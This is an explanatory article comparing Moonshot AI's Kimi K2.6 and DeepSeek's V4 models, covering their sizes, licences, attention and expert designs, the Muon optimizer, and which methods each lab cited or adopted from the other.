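# Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4: what two Chinese labs took from each other's published work

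## The two releases of April 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the large language model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, in a large version called V4-Pro and a small one called V4-Flash. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run all three. Each company had built on methods that the other had published. K2.6 uses an attention design from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek trained V4 with an optimizer that Moonshot had scaled up for large models the year before.

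DeepSeek released V4 with a technical report of more than fifty pages on how it built and tested the model. Moonshot released K2.6 with a blog post and a model card, a short specification sheet with test scores, and appears to have written no full report. Moonshot has not disclosed K2.6's training data or methods, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

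### The companies

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Its head, Yang Zhilin, had earlier worked on two research language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, which left him interested in long context, a model's ability to handle a large amount of text at once. The company launched Kimi in October 2023 as a tool for reading papers and financial reports, according to 李's *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (2026), published on the technology site Leiphone. In late 2024 it spent more than 100 million yuan on advertising in a single month, by one interviewee's account, and some of the users this brought in left within days. By April 2026 its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million and its valuation had reached $18 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

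DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng, became known for its model architecture and cheap training, and for a long time did little marketing. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, was so cheap to run that DeepSeek's prices set off price cuts among Chinese AI companies. R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made the company known worldwide. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day, but it drew little notice. 李 reports that Liang told investors at a closed meeting in 2026 that products for consumers and businesses were interim results of research towards artificial general intelligence, not the goal. Around the time of the V4 release, DeepSeek was seeking outside investment for the first time. It used Moonshot's valuation as a reference for its own, according to a report in The Information cited by 董 (2026) in *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？*, an article for the Chinese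 outlet Phoenix Tech.

### How these models work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. K2.6's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training.

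K2.6 and V4 are both transformers, the standard type of language model. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of 7,168 numbers in K2.6) and passes it through a stack of layers (61 in K2.6). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately.

In the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols, the output for token *t* is the sum of *w*(*s*) · *v*(*s*) over all tokens *s* up to and including *t*, where *w*(*s*) is proportional to exp(*q*(*t*) · *k*(*s*) / √*d*) and *d* is the number of entries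 in the key vector.

Standard attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much attention work in total. The earlier keys and values do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache gains one entry per layer for each token. At its full context of 262,144 tokens, K2.6 holds about 16 million entries (262,144 tokens times 61 layers), and the system rereads them for each token it produces.

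Both labs put much of their design work into making those entries smaller or fewer. K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one small compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values. V4 alternates two newer DeepSeek designs, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) and Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which also shorten the cache by merging the entries of several tokens into one.

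The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and both labs use a mixture of experts (MoE) for them. A layer has many small networks, called experts, instead of one big one. K2.6 has 384 experts in each layer except one. A small router computes a score for each expert, and only the eight with the highest scores process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. Such models therefore have two sizes. The total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while the active parameters, the ones that a single token passes through, largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires outside the attention step. K2.6 has a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones.

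A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer that computes *F*(*x*) from input *x* passes on *x* + *F*(*x*). Without it, signals fade or grow uncontrollably as they pass through dozens of layers. V4 uses a widened form of this connection, which DeepSeek calls Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC).

An optimizer is the rule that changes the parameters during training. After each batch of text, the training software measures the error in the model's predictions and computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Muon, which DeepSeek used for V4, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and makes its update approximately orthogonal before applying it. Roughly, this keeps a few directions from dominating the update. In its technical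 report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the lab credits Muon with faster convergence and more stable training.

### Sizes and licences

The figures below are the labs' own.

| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 (preview) | 24 April 2026 (preview) |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
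| Active share | 3.2% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Context length | 256K tokens | 1M tokens | 1M tokens |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text | Text |
| Pre-training data | Not disclosed | 33 trillion tokens | 32 trillion tokens |
| Licence | Modified MIT | MIT | MIT |

DeepSeek's technical report lists V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters, while the separate documentation by DeepSeek (2026) lists it at 285 billion, presumably because of rounding. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, from December 2025, had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so V4-Pro has about 2.4 times the total but only 1.3 times the active parameters.

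Both labs store most of the weights at four bits per parameter, so K2.6 takes up very roughly half a terabyte and V4-Pro 0.8. Neither fits on an ordinary computer. K2.6 processes images and video with an added vision encoder of 400 million parameters, and Moonshot still describes chat about video as experimental. V4's million-token context stood out among Chinese models in April. Song reports in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system* that most offered between 128K and 256K. K2.6 was at the top of that range.

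Moonshot and DeepSeek both call their models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because it means only that others can download the trained parameters and run them. Moonshot has not shared K2.6's training data, and DeepSeek describes V4's only as public internet text and data licensed from third parties.

According to the official pages, DeepSeek released V4's weights and code under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. K2.6's weights and code have a "Modified MIT License". Under the modification, companies must display the model's name prominently in a product's interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. For almost everyone else, the two licences are effectively the same. The modification dates back to Kimi K2 in July 2025, as the programmer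 Simon Willison pointed out (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Future DeepSeek models may not all be as open. In December 2026 the company published a policy that sorts new models into three tiers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It assigns tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in these areas. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin. The policy does not directly affect the borrowing between the labs, which depends more on published methods than on published weights. An engineer can rebuild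 an attention design from the equations in a paper, but can't learn from the trained parameters alone how they were produced.

Chinese companies had already released other open trillion-parameter models before V4 and K2.6. Moonshot's own K2.5, from January 2026, has the same architecture as K2.6, and the Chinese payments company Ant Group released the open-weight Ling-1T in October 2025. 董 was therefore wrong to write, on the day V4 came out, that DeepSeek and Kimi had the only two such models in China.

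### What each lab stressed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* launch post is mostly about work that runs for hours without human intervention. In one demonstration, K2.6 downloaded a small language model to a Mac and wrote the software to run it in Zig, a little-used programming language. Over 12 hours, more than 4,000 tool calls and 14 rounds of revision, it raised the speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second, about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular program for the same purpose. In another, it spent 13 hours on an eight-year-old open-source engine for matching financial trades, changed more than 4,000 lines of code and raised one measure of throughput from 430,000 to 1.24 million transactions per second. Moonshot's infrastructure team also left a K2.6 agent in charge of monitoring and incident response for five days.

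These are single runs that Moonshot chose for a launch. They show that K2.6 could do such work at least once, but not how often it would succeed on a similar job.

Moonshot's other emphasis was the "agent swarm", in which a coordinating agent splits a task into parts, creates specialised sub-agents to work on them in parallel, and reassigns the work when one stalls. K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. In one of Moonshot's examples, the swarm started with a single CV, used 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable jobs in California, and wrote a tailored CV for each.

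In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) emphasized "affordable million-token context", and it made a million tokens the default across its official services. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, to produce one token at the end of a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so its savings come from the new attention design and from storing and computing some numbers at lower precision, not from a smaller network. These percentages apply at a full million tokens. The advantage would be much smaller on a short prompt, where attention accounts for little of the computation.

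Although V4-Pro was called "affordable", its list price for input was nearly twice that of K2.6. 董 gives V4-Pro's launch price as 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million input tokens and 24 yuan (about $3.40) per million output tokens. Moonshot charged $0.95 and $4.00 for K2.6. DeepSeek's cheap model was V4-Flash, at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output.

The features that the two labs promoted address the same problem. An agent that works for half a day accumulates a long record of commands, results and its own reasoning, which eventually outgrows the context. In some of its tests of K2.6, Moonshot discarded all but the latest round of tool messages once the text passed a threshold. A swarm also helps, because each sub-agent needs only its own part of the record. DeepSeek instead reduced the resources needed to keep the whole record, citing long-running agent tasks as one reason.

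By December 2026 Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a million-token context. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" open-weight model. DeepSeek released the final V4-Pro in August but began sending requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash in September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). As of mid-November, DeepSeek's release list included no V4.1-Pro.

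## What each lab's documents cite from the other

DeepSeek's report on V4 cites two Moonshot papers from 2025. Moonshot appears to have written no technical report on K2.6, but it cites DeepSeek in its reports on two earlier models, Kimi K2 and K2.5.

A lab may cite the other's work because it uses a method from it (adoption), because it tests its own model against the other lab's (comparison), or only in passing (mention). Only adoption shows that one lab built on the other's work.

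### What Moonshot published with K2.6

Moonshot AI's model card for K2.6 links to no report and refers to older models for much of the technical detail. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so anyone who already runs K2.5 can reuse the setup. Its four-bit storage uses the same method as Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. For the tests with tools, Moonshot took the system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a task) from the K2.5 report.

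That report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), dates from 2 February. It refers readers to an older report, *Kimi K2* (2025), for the architecture, the optimizer and the training infrastructure. In the older report, Moonshot credits DeepSeek with the design it started from. The K2.6 card lists "MLA" as the attention mechanism but gives no source, so a reader has to go through all three documents to learn where K2.6's attention comes from.

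The citations are a reliable guide to the architecture, because Moonshot states that it did not change between K2.5 and K2.6, and anyone can check the released files. They are a much weaker guide to the training. Moonshot made K2.5 by training a nearly finished copy of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. It has not explained how it got from K2.5 to K2.6, although the score on Toolathlon, a test of how well a model works with many software tools, rose from 27.8 to 50.0. Since the architecture did not change, most of that gain presumably came from further training. If Moonshot used a DeepSeek training method at that stage, no citation would show it.

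### Moonshot's work in the V4 report

The bibliography of *DeepSeek-V4* has roughly a hundred entries, and two of them are Moonshot papers. One is *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which Liu and colleagues at Moonshot published in February 2025. DeepSeek cites it six times and clearly adopted its recipe. The section on the optimizer follows the paper on several details of the method, including settings, and names one step that DeepSeek does differently.

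Jordan and colleagues, not Moonshot, introduced Muon in 2024. DeepSeek also cites their work in four of the six places where it cites the Moonshot paper. It cites OpenAI's report on its open-weight gpt-oss models for two other techniques used in V4, one in the attention layers and one in the expert networks.

The other Moonshot work that DeepSeek cites is the Kimi K2 report, which appears once, in the first paragraph of the introduction. DeepSeek lists Kimi K2 among "recent open-source efforts", along with models from MiniMax and Qwen and an earlier DeepSeek model. It writes that these models improved general capabilities but still handled very long texts inefficiently, which is the problem V4 is meant to solve. DeepSeek takes nothing from the Kimi K2 report in that passage.

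One of the six citations of Moonshot's Muon paper looks like a mistake. DeepSeek cites the paper as the source of QK-Clip, Moonshot's method of shrinking query and key weights when attention scores grow too large, and explains that V4 can do without the method. But *Kimi K2*, which came out five months after the Muon paper, presents QK-Clip as new and cites the Muon paper only for other parts of the optimizer. DeepSeek should have cited *Kimi K2* for QK-Clip, and already had it in its bibliography.

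Moonshot may have contributed to the mix-up. *Kimi K2.5* cites the Muon paper for the name MuonClip, which is Muon combined with QK-Clip, although it refers readers to the K2 report for the details. The error doesn't change what V4 contains, but with the correct reference, DeepSeek would have cited the Kimi K2 report twice, the second time for a method it had considered and left out.

The V4 report mentions K2.6 itself only as a comparison model in tests. The bibliography has no entry for K2.6 or for the other four comparison models in the main results table, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek seems not to cite the models it compares its own with.

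A reference would have been useful for K2.6, because DeepSeek evidently took many of the model's scores from Moonshot. Of the 19 K2.6 scores in the table, 12 match Moonshot's model card to the decimal. DeepSeek did try to run some tests itself, since it says a few entries are blank because K2.6's servers were too busy to respond. Two of the other seven scores, 87.1 on MMLU-Pro and 36.9 on SimpleQA Verified, are identical to the ones Moonshot had published for K2.5. Both tests draw on general knowledge. Without a reference, there is no way to tell whether K2.6 scored the same as its predecessor on both tests or DeepSeek filled in the older model's numbers.

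### DeepSeek's work in the Kimi documents

Moonshot is more explicit about what it took from DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* describes the model's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and compares the two designs in a table. Moonshot adopted multi-head latent attention and the general layout of the experts, but changed several of the numbers. It also adopted a way to save memory during training, citing the V3 report, in which some intermediate values of the attention step are recalculated when needed instead of stored.

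Moonshot also explains why it chose not to use DeepSeek's DualPipe, a schedule that keeps processors computing while data moves between them. According to Moonshot, DualPipe doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients, which would make it impractical for a model with over a trillion parameters. Moonshot used a more standard schedule that overlaps computation and data transfer to a similar degree.

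The K2 report cites DualPipe and the V4 report cites QK-Clip, but neither lab used the other's method. Each had studied the method closely enough to give a technical reason against it. "Mention" is the nearest label for these two citations, but they may be as good as the adoptions as evidence that the labs read each other's work carefully.

The K2 report also compares Kimi K2 with DeepSeek's models in several places. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3, is one of two open-weight rivals in the main results table. Moonshot compared K2's base model (the model before its final training as an assistant) with V3's, and included V3 and R1 in its safety tests for comparison.

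By the time of *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot was comparing its model with DeepSeek-V3.2 on text tests only, and with a Qwen model on image tests. Moonshot also borrowed V3.2's "discard-all" procedure, which clears an agent's accumulated record when its context fills up so that the agent can keep working. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6 without the procedure and 74.9 with it.

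Moonshot used discard-all again when it tested K2.6 on BrowseComp, and the K2.6 card mentions DeepSeek only in the footnote about this procedure. DeepSeek used the same procedure for V4. This is a kind of adoption, but of a testing procedure that does not change the model's parameters.

The results table on the K2.6 card compares the model with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's own K2.5, but not with any DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's latest model at the time was V3.2, and K2.5 had already beaten it on every text test for which Moonshot listed scores for both, so another comparison would have shown little. Only DeepSeek compared the two April models, K2.6 and V4, because V4 was not yet public when Moonshot tested K2.6.

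### What the dates rule out

K2.6 could not have built on the V4 report, which came out four days later. Its design goes back to Kimi K2, from July 2025. DeepSeek had published some of the techniques used in V4 before April, including mHC, a new form of residual connection described in a paper around the turn of the year. Moonshot's engineers could have read that paper, but the architecture of the K2 series had been in place for months by then.

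V4 came out four days after K2.6, which gave DeepSeek time to add a column for K2.6 to a table, but not to use anything substantial from that model in training V4. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which takes at least about 350,000 steps. Finishing them in four days would have required about one step per second, even without the later stages of training.

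The dates don't show whether researchers at the two labs talked to each other before publication. Nothing in the V4 report suggests that they did. In the acknowledgements, DeepSeek thanks only people who tested the models.

### What a citation proves

A citation shows that a lab knew a work and chose to credit it. If the lab also describes what it took and what it changed, as DeepSeek does with Muon and Moonshot does with the V3 design, that is good evidence that it used the work. Moonshot's case is much easier for outsiders to check, because anyone who downloads K2.6 can find multi-head latent attention in the model's files. Muon is not part of the finished V4, so the evidence that DeepSeek used it is essentially DeepSeek's own word. There is little reason to doubt it, since a company gains nothing by falsely crediting a competitor.

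It is harder to tell how much a borrowed method mattered. DeepSeek changed the attention, the residual connections and the training data at the same time as the optimizer, and the V4 report includes no run of the same model with a different optimizer. V4 might have turned out nearly as well without Muon, or much worse. The number of citations doesn't measure Muon's importance either, because three of the six citations of the Muon paper only repeat that V4 uses Muon.

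A missing citation proves even less. V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer, while V3 had 256. Moonshot had made the same change from V3 when it designed Kimi K2, and it published experiments to justify having more experts. DeepSeek gives no source or reason for its number. It may have followed Moonshot, but it could easily have reached 384 alone, because that number divides evenly among 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 processors and is convenient for any lab that wants more than 256 experts.

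Two labs can also release similar features too close together in time for copying to be likely. K2.6 has an optional mode that keeps all the model's earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, which Moonshot recommends for programming agents. V4 does the same whenever it uses tools. DeepSeek says it did this because V3.2 dropped its reasoning at every new user message and then had to work out again where it was. Anyone who builds agents for long tasks will eventually run into that problem.

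The table lists the citations by date. "Testing only" marks a procedure that a lab used to evaluate its model but not to build it.

| Date | Citing document | Work or model cited | What for | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, revised February 2026 | *Kimi K2* | DeepSeek-V3 | Attention and expert design, saving memory in training | Adoption |
| July 2025, revised February 2026 | *Kimi K2* | DeepSeek-V3 | DualPipe, which Moonshot rejected | Mention |
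| July 2025, revised February 2026 | *Kimi K2* | DeepSeek-V3, V3-0324 and R1 | Rivals in tests | Comparison |
| February 2026 | *Kimi K2.5* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard-all procedure | Adoption (testing only) |
| February 2026 | *Kimi K2.5* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rival in text tests | Comparison |
| 20 April 2026 | K2.6 model card by Moonshot AI | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard-all procedure | Adoption (testing only) |
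| 24 April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | Optimizer | Adoption |
| 24 April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | QK-Clip, which DeepSeek did not use (apparently the wrong paper) | Mention |
| 24 April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Kimi K2 report | Example of recent open models | Mention |
| 24 April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | Kimi K2.6 (no bibliography entry) | Rival in tests | Comparison |

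## DeepSeek's attention and expert design inside Kimi K2.6

The language model in Kimi K2.6 is essentially DeepSeek-V3 with a few numbers changed. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*, a copy of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a script named configuration_deepseek.py.

Moonshot made the changes for Kimi K2, and K2.6 inherited them.

### Multi-head latent attention

An attention layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so one can track grammar, for example, while another tracks names. With ordinary multi-head attention, K2.6 would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of its 64 heads, or 16,384 numbers per token in each layer.

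DeepSeek designed MLA to shrink this. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formulas. With K2.6's sizes, a layer that receives the vector *h*(*t*) for token *t* works as follows:

1. It multiplies *h*(*t*) by a down-projection matrix *D*. The result is the latent vector *c*(*t*) = *D* *h*(*t*), which has only 512 numbers.
2. For each head *i*, two up-projection matrices turn the latent vector into a key, *kᵢ*(*t*) = *Kᵢ* *c*(*t*), and a value, *vᵢ*(*t*) = *Vᵢ* *c*(*t*), of 128 numbers each.
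3. Another matrix computes 64 numbers directly from *h*(*t*), and the layer rotates them by angles that depend on the token's position in the text. All the heads share the result, *r*(*t*).
4. Each head's query has a content part *qᵢ*(*t*) of 128 numbers and a position part *pᵢ*(*t*) of 64. The score for an earlier token *s* is (*qᵢ*(*t*) · *kᵢ*(*s*) + *pᵢ*(*t*) · *r*(*s*)) / √192.

After that, the layer works like any other attention layer. The cache needs to hold only *c* and *r*, 576 numbers per token per layer, because every head's key and value can be computed from them.

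The software doesn't have to rebuild all the earlier keys for each new token, which would greatly reduce the saving from storing *c*. The product *qᵢ*(*t*) · *Kᵢ* *c*(*s*) equals (*Kᵢ*ᵀ *qᵢ*(*t*)) · *c*(*s*), where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix, so the software can apply *Kᵢ*ᵀ once, to the new query, and compare the result directly with the stored latent vectors. For the values, it adds up the weighted latent vectors first and then applies *Vᵢ* once to the sum.

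The trick is also why position is stored separately. Rotary position embedding, which both labs use, rotates queries and keys so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. If the layer rotated the rebuilt keys, a different rotation for each earlier token would come between the query and *Kᵢ*, so the layer could no longer apply *Kᵢ* just once. DeepSeek therefore leaves position out of the latent vector and puts it in the 64 extra numbers.

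MLA's smaller cache requires more arithmetic. Comparing a query with the latent vectors takes 576 multiplications for each earlier token, instead of the 192 needed if the full keys were available. This is usually worthwhile when a model generates one token at a time, because fetching data from memory then tends to take longer than the calculations.

MLA also prevented Moonshot from normalising the queries and keys, a common way to keep attention scores from growing too large in training. *Kimi K2* explains that this wasn't possible because the full keys never exist while the finished model runs, so Moonshot developed QK-Clip instead.

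Moonshot AI's model card for K2.6 doesn't give the size of the latent vector, so the 512 comes from the configuration file of an updated Kimi K2, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. The 64 and the 128 come from the configuration file of a K2.5 variant, also on Hugging Face. These sizes should carry over to K2.6, which inherited its architecture from these two models. DeepSeek V3 uses the same three sizes.

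### How much memory it saves

At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one token takes up 576 × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes in K2.6's cache, or about 70 KB. A full context of 262,144 tokens takes up about 18 GB. The table compares K2.6's cache with those of two other designs, each with 61 layers and 16-bit numbers.

| Attention design | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache at 262,144 tokens |
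|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 heads | 16,384 | 2.0 MB | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 shared keys and values | 2,048 | 250 KB | 65 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 18 GB |

Ordinary attention would need a cache about 28 times as large as MLA's. The cache for a single long conversation would then be about as big as K2.6 itself, and a server that handles many users needs a separate cache for each conversation.

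The factor of 28 somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, though, because developers had other ways to shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value. DeepSeek uses a version with eight shared keys and values as a baseline in *DeepSeek-V4* and describes it as a common configuration. MLA's cache is about 3.6 times smaller than that version's, which is still a large reduction.

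DeepSeek says in the V3 report that MLA performs about as well as ordinary multi-head attention despite its smaller cache, but refers to its earlier V2 model for the evidence.

The number of heads does not affect the size of MLA's cache. V3 has twice as many heads as K2.6 and stores exactly as much per token. Moonshot halved the number of heads to save something other than cache memory.

### Many small experts

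The expert design in V3, Kimi K2 and V4 comes from *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024). At the time, a typical mixture-of-experts layer had 8 or 16 large experts and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepSeek, saw that this made each expert handle very different kinds of text and led several experts to learn the same common knowledge, which wasted parameters.

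They addressed the first problem by cutting each expert into smaller ones and using proportionally more of them for each token, which kept the amount of arithmetic the same. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is cut into four, the layer picks 8 of 64 and has about 4.4 billion combinations. That number is only an illustration, since a model may not make good use of them.

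To address the second problem, Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek added shared experts, which can hold the knowledge that all text requires. They credit a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues with the prototype of this idea.

DeepSeekMoE reports that a model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as a 2.9-billion-parameter model built on GShard, an older expert design, which had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. A 16-billion-parameter version matched Meta's LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation. Both DeepSeekMoE models are far smaller than K2.6, so V3 is better evidence that the design works at a large scale.

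In V3, the router gives each expert *i* a score between 0 and 1 for the input vector *u*. The score is *s*(*i*) = sigmoid(*u* · *e*(*i*)), where *e*(*i*) is a vector that the model learns for that expert. The layer picks eight experts and divides their scores by the sum of all eight, so that the resulting weights *g*(*i*) add up to one. If *Eᵢ* stands for the calculation of expert *i* and *S* for that of the shared expert, the output is

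*u* + *S*(*u*) + Σ *g*(*i*) *Eᵢ*(*u*),

where the sum covers the eight chosen experts.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without load balancing, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, so the router selects them even more often and the rest learn little. Uneven load also wastes hardware, because when the experts are on different processors, the other processors have to wait for the busiest one.

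Dai and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the error that training minimises. Training then has two goals, and a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek found a gentler method for V3. Each expert has an extra number, *b*(*i*), and the layer picks the eight experts with the highest *s*(*i*) + *b*(*i*). After every training step, the software lowers *b*(*i*) by 0.001 for each overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for each underused one. The adjustment affects only which experts the layer picks, and the weights *g*(*i*) still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

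To test the method, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on 578 billion tokens, one with the usual penalties and one with the new method. The new method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and on the programming test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further test on small models suggests that the problem was requiring balance within every text, rather than using a penalty at all. The validation loss (the error on text held back from training) was 2.258 with a penalty that required this, and 2.253 with either the new method or a penalty that required balance only across a whole batch. The looser requirement apparently helped because it lets some experts specialise in code or mathematics, even if that leaves them idle during a novel.

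Moonshot doesn't cite *DeepSeekMoE* in the K2 report, only the reports on V2 and V3. The V4 report does cite Dai and colleagues.

### The three models compared

The table compares V3 with the Kimi models and V4-Pro. "Routed" experts are those the router chooses from, and a "dense" layer has one ordinary feed-forward network instead of experts.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 and K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
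|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers per vector) | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention | MLA | MLA | CSA and HCA |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 384 |
| Active routed experts | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
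| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 49 billion |

Nearly all the parameters are in the routed experts, so the totals follow from a few of these numbers. An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them take the vector from the model's width to the expert's inner width, and the third takes it back. In K2.6, each matrix has 7,168 × 2,048 entries, which comes to about 44 million parameters per expert. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the total is

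384 × 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 × 60 ≈ 1.01 trillion.

V4-Pro has wider experts, and has them in all 61 layers:

384 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 61 ≈ 1.55 trillion.

The same calculation for V3, with 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, gives 654 billion parameters. In both models, the routed experts account for about 97% of all parameters. Attention, the shared experts, the dense layers and the vocabulary make up the rest.

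Each token in K2.6 passes through nine experts per layer, including the shared one. These experts account for about 24 billion of the 32.6 billion active parameters, and much of the rest is in the attention layers. K2.6 has half as many attention heads as V3, which makes its attention matrices much smaller. As a result, it has 13% fewer active parameters than V3 despite having 54% more parameters in total.

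### Why Moonshot started from V3

Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on running the model efficiently, explained the choice on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu soon after Kimi K2's release. Before training K2, Moonshot had tried many alternative architectures in small experiments, and the best only matched V3's. Moonshot saw no point in being different for its own sake. It was already taking two risks with K2, a new optimizer and a much larger model, and didn't want to add a third.

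V3 was also a reassuring model to copy. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens without having to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, and put the cost of the full run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. V3 is about two thirds the size of K2.

Moonshot has published its experiments on the numbers of experts and heads, but not those on alternative architectures. The claim that no alternative beat V3 therefore rests on a post by one engineer, who also jokes in it that every parent finds their own baby the cutest. Still, it would be an odd claim to invent, because it credits a competitor with the best design Moonshot could find.

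The other limit was cost. According to Shaowei Liu, Moonshot considered V3's costs about the most it could afford, so K2 had to be better than V3 without costing more to train and run. Moonshot kept V3's framework but changed the number of experts, heads and dense layers, and the grouping of experts.

### More experts

*Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number that are active. V3 has a sparsity of 32 (256 divided by 8). To find out whether a higher value would help, Moonshot trained small models with eight active experts and one shared expert each. Only the total number of experts varied, so the amount of arithmetic per token stayed the same.

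Adding experts consistently lowered the loss. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation as models with a sparsity of 48. Models with a sparsity of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and those with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

The last figure means that Moonshot could expect the same loss as with V3's sparsity using about 13% less training computation, but with 50% more experts to store. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64, which did even better, but chose 48 (384 divided by 8) because more experts make the model harder to train and run.

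These experiments each used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot was therefore relying on a trend to hold as compute grew by a factor of several thousand. It also ran the experiments with the Muon optimizer, so the exact numbers may not apply to V3, which DeepSeek trained with the older AdamW.

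### Fewer heads

V3 has 128 attention heads, about twice as many heads as layers. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek chose so many to make better use of the processors' memory bandwidth. The extra heads add a lot of computation in long texts, because every head scores every earlier token.

Moonshot calculated that, with 384 experts and a 128,000-token text, doubling the attention heads from 64 to 128 would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83%. The experts' computation stays the same, so attention must already account for about five sixths of the total at that length with 64 heads.

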